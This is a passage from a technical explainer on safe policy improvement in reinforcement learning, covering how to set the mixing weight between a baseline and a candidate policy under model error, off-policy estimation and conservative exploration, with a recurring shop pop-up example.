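with a guaranteed gain of 𝔸²/(2γDS). If the formula gives more than 1, the method adopts the candidate completely.

Metelli and colleagues prove that this guarantee is never worse than the one conservative policy iteration uses. If the policies differ completely and the advantages span the widest possible range, the two are the same, apart from a factor γ that Kakade and Langford drop for simplicity. The comparison is with the simple rule based on R, however, and not with the full theorem, which can be better still. The machine shows this:

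| How α is chosen | α | Guaranteed change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, with R = 2 | 0.00125 | +0.6 cents | +1.2 cents |
| Safe policy iteration | 0.028 | +13.9 cents | +16.7 cents |
| Best α in the full theorem | 0.046 | +19.1 cents | +19.1 cents |
| Candidate alone | 1 | −$8 | −$8 |

Safe policy iteration guarantees over 20 times as much improvement as the simple rule, but like the full theorem, it needs information about the worn machine. Related bounds led to trust-region methods, which limit how far each update can move a policy. However, *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) says that TRPO, the best-known of these methods, "cannot be considered safe".

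The methods also differ over many updates. Metelli and colleagues tested them on a chain of 50 states with exact values and γ = 0.9, starting from random actions. Safe policy iteration with a single weight found the optimal policy in 44 updates, while a version with a looser bound took almost 300. Conservative policy iteration approaches the optimum but never reaches it, because its α shrinks along with 𝔸. In safe policy iteration, D and S also shrink as the policy approaches the candidate, so α can grow to 1.

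Estimating advantages from samples required many transitions, even on a chain of four states. At γ = 0.5 and the strictest accuracy setting tested, conservative policy iteration took 262 updates on average and safe policy iteration took 16.5. Each update used 1.9 million sampled transitions, so the totals were roughly 500 million and 32 million. Both methods stopped at a return of about 1.6, below the optimum of 1.8, because they could no longer guarantee an improvement.

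### Compared with replacing the policy outright

Ordinary policy iteration needed one update on the 50-state chain. It replaces the current policy with the greedy one, which takes the action with the highest advantage in every state. If the advantages are exact, the greedy policy's expected advantage is never negative, so every term in the performance difference lemma is zero or more. Setting α = 1 then can't reduce performance, and a smaller α only slows improvement. Small steps are meant for candidates whose expected advantage is negative in some states.

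Even when candidates are imperfect, small steps may not lead to a better final policy than replacing the policy outright. Ghavamzadeh and Lazaric (2012) compared the two approaches in *Conservative and Greedy Approaches to Classification-Based Policy Iteration*, where a classifier learns the candidate. Small, conservative updates improved the policy every time, but they needed more rounds, and therefore more samples, to reach the same accuracy. They could also settle on a policy no better than the one found by replacement. Eshwar and colleagues likewise found that conservative policy iteration did poorly on a 50-state chain because it learned slowly.

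Replacing the policy outright can fail because a model of the advantages that fits the states the current policy visits may be badly wrong in the states the next policy visits. The update after that may then undo the change. Metelli and colleagues reproduced this on a four-state chain by fitting the values with a curve too simple to represent them. Policy iteration alternated between two equally poor policies, while safe policy iteration reached the optimum.

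A constant α of 0.5 also reached the optimum in that test, and very quickly. This value is hundreds of times larger than the weights the simple rule usually gives, which suggests that the theory is often far too cautious. But the researchers picked 0.5 after trying four values, and someone with a live system can't try values freely.

How much the slowness matters therefore depends on where the learning happens. In a simulator nobody suffers from a bad intermediate policy, so it makes sense to use whichever method finds the best final one. If every updated policy is used on real visitors or patients, a guarantee for every step is worth more because each policy affects them.

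## How does model error limit alpha?

The bounds in the previous section assume that the candidate's advantages are known. In practice, they usually come from a learned model, whose transition probabilities are estimates. The candidate's maximum safe weight then depends on how much the model's errors can change a policy's return.

### From one-step errors to returns

Let Ĵ(π) be the return of a policy π in the learned model, and V̂(s) the value of state s there. The telescoping sum that proved the performance difference lemma also works with the model's values. For any episode of π in the real system,

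Σ_t γᵗ r_t = V̂(s₀) + Σ_t γᵗ [r_t + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t)]

If the model were right, the bracket would average zero, because V̂(s) is the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. But V̂ rests on the model's probabilities P̂, while the next state actually follows P. Averaging over episodes therefore leaves

J(π) − Ĵ(π) = γ Σ_{s,a} μ_π(s,a) Σ_s′ [P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)] V̂(s′)

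In the shop's model, a visitor who always sees pop-ups is worth $15, and one who has left is worth nothing. The model's return rate is too high by one third, so it overvalues each pop-up by 0.9 × 1/3 × 15 = $4.50. A visitor sees 1.43 discounted pop-ups, so the total error is $6.43, which is the gap between the $15 the shop expected and the $8.57 it got.

Since P is unknown, the shop has to use the bound e(s,a) instead. If rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, no value can be further from zero than R_max/(1 − γ), so

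|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ (γR_max/(1 − γ)) Σ_{s,a} μ_π(s,a) e(s,a)

Chow and colleagues prove this bound, which is a version of the simulation lemma. An error on an action that π never takes, or in a state that it never reaches, does not add to the bound.

The occupancy μ_π in this bound is the true one, which nobody knows for an untried policy. The derivation works equally well with the real system and the model swapped, and then the weights are the policy's occupancy in the model, μ̂_π, which a computer can calculate. Subtracting the bound from the model's prediction gives a lower bound on the candidate's return before anyone has tried it:

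L_c = Ĵ(π_c) − (γR_max/(1 − γ)) Σ_{s,a} μ̂_c(s,a) e(s,a)

Because e(s,a) covers every action in every state at once, L_c holds even for a candidate chosen for its good performance in the model.

The first bound can be very loose, though. For the pop-up, with R_max = $6 and the true error of 2/3, it allows a difference of $51, eight times the real one. It is this loose because it allows for values anywhere between −$60 and $60, while the model's values only run from $0 to $15. Since the differences between P and P̂ add up to zero, half the span of V̂, here $7.50, can replace R_max/(1 − γ). This lowers the bound to $6.43, which equals the real difference.

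### The cost of trusting the model completely

Now suppose someone adopts the policy with the highest return in the model. The model may overrate this policy, and it may also underrate the policy that is really best, so the bound applies twice. Let e_max be the largest model error of any action in any state. Discounted time adds up to 1/(1 − γ), so Chow and colleagues get

J(π*) − J(π_c) ≤ 2γR_max e_max/(1 − γ)²

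where π* is the truly optimal policy. With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and e_max = 0.1, the right-hand side is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1/0.01 = 18. All returns lie between −10 and 10, so no policy could lose more than 20 anyway, and the theorem rules out very little.

An error of 0.1 isn't a sign of a bad model. It means that the model puts at most 5% of the probability on the wrong next states. For one action with m possible next states and N observations, Chow and colleagues use the formula

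e = √((2/N) ln((2ᵐ − 2)/δ))

With δ = 0.05, the pop-up's three observations give an error bound of e = 1.57, where the maximum possible error is 2. Reducing e to 0.1 would take 738 observations. In a grid with 25 states and four actions, where all the bounds must hold at the same time, it takes about 5,000 observations of every action in every state.

The guarantee relative to the baseline is a little better. Petrik and colleagues suggest treating the model as exact for the baseline's actions, because the data usually come from running the baseline. The model then gives the baseline's true return. The candidate's return in the model is at least as high, so its true return can be at most 9 below the baseline's.

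Part of the remaining looseness comes from double counting, as Lobel and Parr (2024) show in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The usual derivation lets the model misplace another 5% of the probability at every step. After 20 steps that adds up to all of it, and the total keeps growing. In fact at least 95% of the overlap between the true and the modelled distribution survives each step, so at least 0.95²⁰, or 36%, is left after 20. Summing the overlap over time gives, for rewards between 0 and 1 that the model gets right,

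|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e_max/2))

With rewards rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, the example's limit falls from 9 to 6.2 for a single policy, and from 18 to 12.4 for the loss of the model's best policy. Lobel and Parr give a case that attains the single-policy bound, so it cannot be tightened without further assumptions. In their case, the real system stays in a rewarding state forever, while in the model it moves to a worthless state with probability e_max/2 at each step.

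At γ = 0.99 even this bound is 166 for a single policy, when returns span 200. The old bound was 990.

### A safe weight for a per-episode mixture

A lower bound on the candidate's return is enough to set α if the choice between the policies happens once per episode. The return of such a mixture is a weighted average of the two policies' returns, so

J_episode(α) ≥ J(π_b) − α [J(π_b) − L_c]

The loss stays within the tolerance ζ as long as α [J(π_b) − L_c] ≤ ζ. When L_c is below J(π_b), the largest safe weight is therefore

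α = min{1, ζ/(J(π_b) − L_c)}

The limit on α is 1 when L_c is at least J(π_b). If L_c holds with probability 1 − δ, so does the guarantee. If the baseline's return is uncertain, the denominator must use an upper bound on that return in place of J(π_b).

Suppose the baseline's return is 10, the candidate's return is at least 2, and the user will accept a loss of 1. Then α = 1/(10 − 2) = 0.125. If the candidate's true return is 2, the mixture's return is 1 below the baseline's, while full adoption would lose 8. If the candidate's true return is 14, the mixture gains 0.5, while full adoption would gain 4.

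If no expected loss is allowed (ζ = 0), the only safe weight is 0 whenever L_c is below J(π_b). Once L_c reaches J(π_b), the rule sets the weight to 1. A per-episode mixture therefore doesn't help in this case, because the only choices are to reject the candidate or adopt it fully.

The next table combines this rule with the error bounds, again using γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1. The baseline earns 5, the candidate earns 8 in the model, and the tolerance is 1.

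| Largest model error | Safe α, simple bound | Safe α, Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The weight never falls below 1/15, or about 0.07, because no policy can earn less than −10. So even with a useless model, the mixture can include some of the candidate policy, as long as the tolerance is positive.

With only three observations, the shop likewise can't rule out that visitors who see the pop-up never come back. But it knows that the first pop-up pays $6, so L_c = $6. With a tolerance of 50 cents, it can show pop-ups to 0.5/4 = 12.5% of visitors. This actually loses 18 cents per visitor, though it would have gained 62.5 cents if the model had been right.

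Lowering alpha reduces the damage from a wrong estimate but doesn't correct the estimate. The shop's model predicts that switching completely would gain $5, when it would actually lose $1.43. At α = 0.01, the model predicts a gain of 5 cents and the actual result is a loss of 1.4 cents, so the model is wrong by the same proportion and in the same direction. Only more information about the pop-up can correct the estimate.

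### A safe weight for a per-step mixture

For a per-step mixture, the return of the candidate on its own is not enough, because the mixture may do worse than both policies. Kakade and Langford's theorem uses the policy advantage 𝔸 instead. Suppose someone has an estimate 𝔸̂ that is wrong by at most η. The true 𝔸 is then at least m = 𝔸̂ − η, and putting this margin into the theorem gives

J(π_α) − J(π_b) ≥ (α/(1 − γ)) · (m − 2αγε/(1 − γ(1 − α)))

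where ε must be an upper limit on the candidate's expected advantage or disadvantage in any state. If the estimate doesn't exceed η, then m is zero or negative, and so is the right-hand side at every positive α. However small the step, the theorem can't certify an improvement.

If m is positive, small enough weights are certain to help. Setting the derivative of the bound to zero gives the best one:

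α = ((1 − γ)/γ) · (√(2ε/(2ε − m)) − 1)

with a cap at 1. For small margins this is about (1 − γ)m/(4γε), so halving the margin halves the step and cuts the guaranteed gain to a quarter. Since the margin can't exceed ε, the weight can't exceed 0.41(1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.9 that is 0.046, even with perfect estimates.

The machine from the previous section had 𝔸 = 1 and ε = 1. Here is what happens to its best weight if the estimate is still 1 but may be wrong:

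| Possible error η | Best α | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.046 | 19.1 cents |
| 0.1 | 0.039 | 14.8 cents |
| 0.5 | 0.017 | 4.0 cents |
| 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.1 cents |
| 1 or more | 0 | none |

The same subtraction works in the sharper bound of Metelli and colleagues, where the best weight becomes (1 − γ)m/(γDS).

Kakade and Langford make the same subtraction in conservative policy iteration, but they stop when the estimate is less than twice the possible error. An estimate between one and two times the error would still justify a tiny step, but allowing arbitrarily tiny steps would remove the limit on the number of rounds.

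A positive tolerance relaxes the rule here too. If the machine's estimate were 0.5 with a possible error of 1, the margin would be −0.5 and no weight could guarantee an improvement, but a weight of 0.023 would still limit any loss to 20 cents.

In the shop's model, the pop-up has an advantage of 6 + 0.6 × 10 − 10 = $2. If no visitors came back, the advantage would be 6 − 10 = −$4, so the estimate may be $6 too high and the shop can't certify any improvement. If the shop had shown the pop-up 39 times and seen 26 visitors return, the return rate would look the same, but e would be 0.43 and η would be $1.96, just below the $2 estimate. The shop could then certify an improvement with a very small weight.

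Even with a perfect model, errors can also come from the simplified functions often needed to approximate values in large problems. To address this, Eshwar and colleagues choose a function f that is never higher than the expected reward under the current policy plus the discounted expected value of f at the next state, which ensures that f can't exceed that policy's true value. They then derive the mixing weight that maximises a lower bound based on f.

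The new policy is guaranteed to earn at least f plus a calculated amount, but that total may still be less than the current policy earns. Checking the condition on f exactly also requires the true transition probabilities, so the method doesn't protect against a wrong model. In a simulated inventory problem with 50 stock levels, cautious value estimates helped more than cautious policy updates. The version that used f but replaced the current policy outright had the best average results, while the mixing version was competitive but varied more between runs.

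Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine mixing with a penalty that lowers the estimated value of actions the candidate takes more often than the policy that generated the data. With exact data, the mixture is guaranteed to do at least as well as that policy, with a minimum gain proportional to α and to the penalty. When data is limited, the penalty must be large enough to outweigh the sampling error, much as 𝔸̂ must exceed η. But a large penalty also moves the candidate closer to the baseline, which leaves less to gain.

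### Which errors matter in a small step

A model of a hospital or a market will be badly wrong somewhere. For a small per-step weight, most of those errors hardly matter. To see why, apply the simulation bound to the mixture itself and follow Petrik and colleagues in treating the model as exact for the baseline's actions. Only the actions drawn from the candidate then contribute, and they make up a share α of the total:

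|J(π_α) − Ĵ(π_α)| ≤ α · (γR_max/(1 − γ)) · Σ_s μ_α(s) Σ_a π_c(a|s) e(s,a)

Here μ_α(s) is the mixture's occupancy of state s. Its distance from the baseline's occupancy, μ_b, is at most proportional to α, so replacing μ_α with μ_b changes the right-hand side by only O(α²). To first order, only errors on the candidate's actions in states the baseline already visits matter, and their effect is proportional to α.

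In the shop, this first-order calculation with the exact error predicts that the model will overstate the mixture's return by 75 cents at α = 0.1. The actual overstatement is 73 cents, since the model predicts $10.50 and the real return is $9.77.

The same reasoning shows where η comes from. The model calculates an action's advantage from the states that may follow it, so an error of e(s,a) shifts the advantage by at most γR_max e(s,a)/(1 − γ). Averaging over the states that the baseline visits gives

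η ≤ γR_max Σ_s μ_b(s) Σ_a π_c(a|s) e(s,a)

With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, if every candidate action has an error of 0.1, η can be as large as 0.9. In that case, the candidate's actions would have to look better than the baseline's by more than 0.9 on average before the theorem allowed any step.

So someone who wants to take a small step only needs to know what the candidate's actions do in ordinary situations, and doesn't need an accurate model of the whole system. But the baseline's log contains few examples of those actions.

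Model errors in states that the baseline never visits matter more as α grows. Suppose a model of the machine is right about new machines but assumes that a hard run on a worn machine still earns $2, when it really earns nothing. (This error is in the rewards rather than the transitions, but it has the same kind of effect.) The baseline never wears the machine out, so the model is exact in every state that the baseline visits. At α = 0.01 the model predicts a gain of 10 cents and the real gain is 8.3 cents, but at α = 1 it predicts a return of $20 and the real return is $2.

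## How can alpha be chosen from a fixed set of data?

Unlike the rules in the previous section, High Confidence Policy Improvement, the method of Thomas and colleagues, does not need a bound on the error of the model or of an estimated advantage. It estimates a mixture's return directly from logged episodes, chooses α by cross-validation, and tests the resulting mixture on data not used in the search. If the mixture fails the test, the method returns "no solution found" and the baseline stays in use.

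### Estimating a return from another policy's log

The log shows how well the baseline did, and the shop wants to know how well some other policy π would have done. Importance sampling estimates this by reweighting the logged episodes, so that those π would have produced more often count for more. The weight of an episode is

w = Π_t π(a_t|s_t) / π_b(a_t|s_t)

The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio and nobody needs to know them. If R is the return of one episode, the average of wR over the baseline's episodes is

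E_b[wR] = Σ Pr_b(episode) · [Pr_π(episode)/Pr_b(episode)] · R = J(π)

Suppose the shop had shown the pop-up at random on 10% of visits and wants to estimate what it would earn by showing it on half of them. One visitor saw a banner, then a pop-up, and never came back. That visitor brought in 4 + 0.9 × 6 = $9.40. The weight is (0.5/0.9) × (0.5/0.1) = 2.78, so this visitor counts as $26.11. A visitor who saw one banner and left counts as (0.5/0.9) × 4 = $2.22.

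The baseline's action probabilities must be known, and the baseline must sometimes take each action that π takes. If it never takes some of them, the estimate is too low on average, provided returns can't be negative. Thomas and colleagues rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so this error is on the safe side.

### Three lower bounds

Weighted returns vary enormously. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) simulated 100,000 episodes of mountain car, a test problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The weighted returns averaged 0.191, but the largest was about 316 and the largest possible was about 2.5 billion. Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the largest possible value, gave a lower bound of −5.8 million, even though the return can't be negative.

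Their remedy is to cut every weighted return down to some threshold c if it is higher. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the new average is also a lower bound on J(π). If the n cut-off values have mean Ȳ and variance V, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) ≥ Ȳ − √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

A low threshold c throws away part of the return, while a high one makes the last term of the bound large. The method picks c using one twentieth of the episodes and computes the bound from the rest. On the mountain car data, the best threshold was around 100, and the lower bound rose to 0.154.

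This concentration inequality gives an exact guarantee for a log of any size, as long as the episodes are independent and the environment doesn't change. High Confidence Policy Improvement can also use two approximate bounds. Student's t-test treats the average weighted return as normally distributed and subtracts a multiple of its standard error. The bootstrap resamples the data 2,000 times with replacement to estimate how much the average varies, then corrects for bias and skew. These two lower bounds are usually higher, but their error rates can exceed δ, so Thomas and colleagues call the method only "semi-safe" when it uses them.

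They compared all three on artificial data with a heavy upper tail, allowing a 5% error rate. The concentration inequality made no errors in 100,000 trials, so it was far more cautious than necessary. The t-test was too cautious with few samples, but its error rate approached 5% as the number of samples grew. The bootstrap's error rate stayed around 5%, although *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) reports a rate slightly above 5% in a later run of a million trials.

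### One candidate, one test

Suppose each bad policy has a 5% chance of passing a test. If someone tests two bad policies and adopts whichever passes, the chance of a mistake can be as high as 10%. With ten bad policies and independent errors, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance is higher still when an optimiser searches thousands of policies for the highest lower bound, and Thomas found that choosing and testing a policy on the same data produced far too many errors.

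High Confidence Policy Improvement therefore tests only one policy, on fresh data:

1. Put a fifth of the episodes in a search set and the other four fifths in a test set.
2. Divide the search set into up to 20 parts. For each α, leave out one part at a time, find the candidate whose mixture with the baseline scores best on the remaining parts, and score that mixture on the part left out.
3. Keep the α with the highest average score, and search for a candidate again using the whole search set.
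4. Compute a lower bound on the return of this one mixture from the test set. If the bound reaches the minimum return that the user has set, return the mixture. Otherwise return "no solution found".

A mixture's score is its estimated return if the search data suggest that it will pass the test, and its predicted lower bound otherwise. This steers the search away from policies that have high estimated returns but would be impossible to certify.

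The weight α limits how far the search can move from the baseline. In an example from the paper, the baseline takes an action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5. The baseline contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the candidate adds between 0 and 0.5, so the mixture takes that action with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. At α = 0.1, the range shrinks to between 0.36 and 0.46.

When the search set is small, an unrestricted search tends to find a policy that fits noise in the data and then fails the held-out test. A small α excludes most of these policies but also some good ones, and cross-validation estimates which α best balances the two. Here α limits overfitting, whereas in the previous section's formula it limited the loss itself. The safety guarantee comes entirely from the held-out test, so it would be just as valid at α = 1. A badly chosen α makes the method return no policy more often, but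 it doesn't raise the chance of returning a bad policy above δ.

That guarantee covers all logs, including those for which the method returns no solution, so a large share of the policies it does return can be bad. Suppose that out of 100 logs, 5 lead to a bad policy, 5 to a good one and 90 to no solution. The method satisfies the guarantee at δ = 0.05, yet half of the policies it returns are bad. Thomas makes the same point with a more extreme case, and in the thesis dropped the name "high confidence policy improvement" because the method doesn't guarantee an improvement. Conservative policy iteration guarantees one when the current policy is far enough from the best, but Thomas and colleagues found that it needed impractically many episodes.

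The minimum return can also differ from the baseline's true return. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues set the minimum to an estimate of the baseline's return. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024), in *CSPI-MT*, object that this ignores the uncertainty in the estimate. If the shop estimates the banner's return at $9.80 when it is really $10, a policy worth $9.90 can correctly pass the test and still earn less than the banner. Cho and colleagues avoid this by directly estimating the difference between the two policies' returns.

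### Why mixtures are easier to test

When the data come from the baseline, a mixture's weight at each step is

π_α(a|s)/π_b(a|s) = 1 − α + α · π_c(a|s)/π_b(a|s)

This is never below 1 − α. A candidate that never randomises, by contrast, gives zero weight to every episode in which the baseline deviated from it even once. The ratio π_c/π_b averages 1 over the baseline's actions. If its variance is v, the variance of the mixture's ratio is only α²v. With the same v in every state, the average squared weight of an episode with T steps is

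E_b[w²] = (1 + α²v)ᵀ

In a simple example, each episode has 20 identical decisions between two actions. The first action earns 1/20 each time and the second earns nothing. The baseline picks the first action 40% of the time, so its return is 0.4. The candidate always picks the first action and earns 1, so v = 1/0.4 − 1 = 1.5. The table gives each mixture's true return minus 1.65 standard errors for 400 test episodes, which is roughly the 95% lower bound a t-test would give. This value must be at least 0.4 for the mixture to pass.

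| α | True return | Standard deviation of one weighted return | Approximate lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.406 | 0.13 | 0.395 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.426 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 1.03 | 0.435 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 2.6 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 21.6 | −1.1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 9,537 | −786 |

At α = 0.01 the gain is too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation in returns, and from α = 0.3 upwards the variation in the weights hides it. Adopting the learned policy fully (α = 1) would more than double the return, but the test can't establish that. A real log of 400 episodes would almost certainly contain none in which the baseline picked the first action 20 times in a row, so the estimate at α = 1 would be zero.

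This is partly a weakness of importance sampling, since anyone could see from the same log that the first action gives a higher reward. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes an estimator that starts from a model's predictions and uses importance weights only to correct their errors. In a mountain car experiment, the researchers mixed each candidate policy with the baseline at weights from 0.1 to 1 and chose the mixture with the highest lower bound. If no bound was high enough, they kept the baseline. The new estimator led to much larger improvements than plain importance sampling, with which the researchers could not accept policies far from the baseline.

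Most of the candidates in that experiment were good, which favours a less cautious method. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with candidates trained to perform as badly as possible. With 5,000 episodes, the new estimator was at least as safe as the old one.

### What happened in the experiments

Thomas and colleagues tested their method with δ = 0.05 on mountain car, on a four-by-four grid and on an advertising simulator fitted to real company data. On mountain car, the method with the exact bound certified an improvement with 900 episodes when the search was unrestricted, and with 400 when it used cross-validated mixing. The 900 figure is rough because the unrestricted search was only tried on logs of 50, 200, 900 and 5,000 episodes. With 5,000 episodes, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

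An algorithm called Daedalus runs the method repeatedly. In each round, it collects new episodes with the most promising policy that has passed a test so far, then looks for a better one. It found improvements after as few as 50 episodes when it used the bootstrap.

Daedalus, which searches in repeated rounds, made better use of the data than a single search. After 200 episodes of mountain car, it reached a return between 0.7 and 0.86, while a single search with either of the approximate bounds reached about 0.6. Daedalus collected its later episodes with better policies, which made it easier to certify other good ones. It uses cross-validated mixing only until its first improvement, because using it longer took much more computing time and helped little.

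On mountain car, the method wrongly declared a policy safe less than 0.6% of the time, below the 5% limit set by δ. It made no errors on the other two problems, but the advertising results come from only ten trials, too few to distinguish an error rate of zero from one of 5%.

The guarantee also applies to each round separately. Over k rounds, the chance of accepting at least one bad policy can be as high as kδ. At δ = 0.05, this limit reaches 1 after 20 rounds, so it guarantees nothing. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper, which gave the limit as 2δ. The version of Daedalus in the experiments also reuses old test episodes, which have already influenced the policies it ran and therefore the candidates it found later. With the concentration inequality, its guarantee is exact only up to the first change of policy.

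Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018) point out in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* that repeated rounds may also keep the search in a small region. Estimates are most precise for policies similar to the one that collected the data, so these are the most likely to pass the test. To avoid this, they suggest collecting data with several different policies that have passed.

### Testing several weights at once

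Testing only one α can miss a slightly smaller one that would have passed. When Laroche and colleagues used the method as a benchmark, they tested eleven mixtures, from the pure baseline to the pure candidate, on the same held-out data and chose the one with the highest bound. They did not correct for the number of tests, so the nominal confidence level no longer held. The method was still too cautious for their grid, and their best compromise was δ = 0.9, a confidence level of only 10%.

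A simple correction is to divide the permitted error, δ, among the tests. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) tests each of l policies at level δ/(l + 1), and the extra share covers an upper bound on the baseline's return. For ten weights and δ = 0.05, this raises the margin from about 1.65 to 2.61 standard errors. *Policy Learning with Abstention* also divides δ among five candidates. Instead of mixing, these candidates use the baseline for some people. In the paper's simulations of one-off treatment decisions, this approach found improvements more often than High Confidence Policy Improvement once there were about 1,000 samples.

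Cho and colleagues use a smaller margin by accounting for the way estimates for similar policies tend to have correlated errors. They studied one-off decisions in which everyone with a score above some cutoff gets a treatment. Mixtures with neighbouring weights are also very similar, so the same correction should work for a grid of alphas, but they didn't test this. In a simulation where no cutoff beat the baseline, adopting the cutoff with the highest estimated gain was a mistake more than 80% of the time. All the methods with a held-out test stayed within the permitted error rate.

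High Confidence Policy Improvement with an exact bound never found a better cutoff where one existed. At a 5% error level, the new method succeeded more than twice as often as the t-test version in two simulations, and 50% more often on data from French job seekers. Most of this advantage seems to come from more precise estimates, because a version that tested only one cutoff did just as well.

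## Can alpha be raised safely while the system learns?

The tests in the previous section work from a fixed log, and the shop's three pop-ups are too few for any of them. But the shop can add to the log by showing the pop-up to some of its visitors. Researchers call this kind of learning in use "conservative exploration" when the system must never do much worse than the baseline.

Suppose the shop accepts a loss of 50 cents per visitor. It can then show pop-ups to 12.5% of visitors under the rule for per-episode mixtures. The pop-up beats the banner only if more than four in nine visitors come back after seeing it. The true rate is one in three, so an ordinary 95% confidence interval will typically rule out four in nine after about 70 pop-ups. Those 70 pop-ups go to about 47 visitors, each of whom earns the shop $1.43 less than a banner visitor would. The shop therefore needs about 370 visitors,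 and loses about $67, to find out that the pop-up is worse than the banner.

The system has to track a lower and an upper bound on the candidate's return as it learns. The lower bound limits α. As data come in, this bound rises from $6 towards the true return of $8.57, so the permitted α rises towards 35%, even though the candidate is worse than the baseline. The shop should stop using the pop-up once the upper bound falls below the baseline's $10, because the pop-up then has no prospect of beating the baseline.

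### A budget, or a limit in every episode

Most work on conservative exploration applies the safety condition to the running total. After any number of episodes, the sum of the expected returns so far must be at least a threshold times that number. An algorithm can therefore run the baseline first to build up a surplus, then use the surplus to offset later shortfalls. With a threshold of $9.50, the shop could build up a surplus of $164.50 by showing banners to 329 visitors. That would be enough to show only pop-ups to the next 47 visitors, even in the worst case, where each brings in $3.50 less than the threshold.

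Li and colleagues set a stricter condition, which every single episode must meet:

Pr( J(π_k) ≥ J_min for every episode k ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here π_k is the policy that runs in episode k and J_min is the threshold. The tolerance ζ = J(π_b) − J_min must be positive. A surplus from earlier episodes can no longer offset a later shortfall, so the 330th visitor has the same protection as the first. The probability also covers all episodes together, whereas Daedalus's guarantee in the previous section applied to each round separately.

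Li and colleagues support the stricter condition with the example of a robot that should not get damaged in any episode while it learns to walk. Their condition doesn't quite guarantee that, because it limits only the expected return.

### StepMix

StepMix, the first of their two algorithms, is for tasks with a fixed number of steps H, no discounting and rewards between 0 and 1. Before each episode it does the following:

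1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the counts so far.
2. Work out an optimistic policy. This policy takes the action with the highest upper confidence bound on its long-run value in every state. Rarely tried actions have wide confidence intervals, so the policy tries them unless they are clearly bad.
3. Build H + 1 candidates. Candidate h follows the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy after that, so candidate H is the pure baseline and candidate 0 the pure optimistic policy.
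4. Compute a lower confidence bound L_h on the return of each candidate.
5. Find the smallest h for which L_h is at least J_min. If it is 0, run the optimistic policy. If no candidate passes, run the baseline, which is safe by assumption even if the data can't yet show it. Otherwise mix candidate h with its neighbour h − 1, which just fails, giving the neighbour the weight

ρ = (L_h − J_min) / (L_h − L_{h−1})

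For example, suppose there are three steps, the threshold is 2, and the lower bounds are 2.2 for the baseline, 2.1 for candidate 2, 1.8 for candidate 1 and 1.2 for the optimistic policy. Candidate 2 is the last to meet the threshold, so ρ = (2.1 − 2)/(2.1 − 1.8) = 1/3. The system follows the baseline at the first step, picks the optimistic action with probability 1/3 at the second, and follows the optimistic policy at the third. The weight α on the optimistic policy is therefore 0, then 1/3, then 1.

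The formula assumes a straight-line return, which per-step mixtures don't usually have. Here it works because candidates h and h − 1 differ only at step h. There is only one random choice that matters, so the episode follows one of two plans, and StepMix has computed a bound for each of them. Li and colleagues prove this using occupancies. Up to step h the two candidates visit the same states equally often. At step h the mixture's action probabilities are the weighted average by definition, and afterwards both candidates act alike, so the same weights carry through to the end. The return is therefore

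J(mixture) = (1 − ρ) J_h + ρ J_{h−1}

where J_h is the true return of candidate h. Replacing the true returns with their lower bounds gives exactly J_min, or 2 in the example.

The candidates also let StepMix move from the baseline towards the optimistic policy. Following the baseline for h steps and the optimal policy afterwards can't be worse than following the baseline throughout. So as the estimates improve, the lower bounds of all the candidates, including the fully optimistic policy, eventually exceed the threshold. Early on, typically only the pure baseline passes, and StepMix then experiments at the last step of the episode, where a mistake has the fewest consequences.

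### One draw for the whole episode

The second algorithm, EpsMix, leaves out the intermediate candidates and draws either the baseline or the optimistic policy for each episode. It sets α by the earlier rule for per-episode mixtures, with a lower bound in place of the baseline's return:

α = (L_b − J_min) / (L_b − L_c)

L_b and L_c are the lower bounds on the returns of the baseline and the optimistic policy. With the numbers above, α = 0.2/1.0 = 0.2. The optimistic policy then runs in one episode in five on average, although its return is only known to be at least 1.2. The threshold of 2 therefore holds only as an average over the random choice of policy. Li and colleagues call EpsMix less conservative than StepMix for this reason.

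The contrast is smaller than it sounds, because StepMix's guarantee also averages over a random draw. Only one random choice matters in StepMix, so the system could make it at the start of the episode too. It would then run candidate 1 in one episode out of three, with a lower bound of 1.8, which is also below the threshold. StepMix does keep the two possible plans closer together in this example.

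### What the safety condition costs

The usual measure of an online learner is its regret, the total return it loses over K episodes compared with running the optimal policy from the start. For both StepMix and EpsMix, with S states and A actions, Li and colleagues prove a regret of at most

Õ( √(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SAΔ(1/ζ² + S/ζ) )

where Δ is the gap between the optimal return and the baseline's, and Õ means that the expression leaves out constants and logarithms. The first term is also the best possible rate for a learner with no safety condition. Safety adds the last term, which doesn't grow with K except through logarithms. A tighter tolerance makes it larger, though, and when ζ is small, halving it roughly quadruples the cost.

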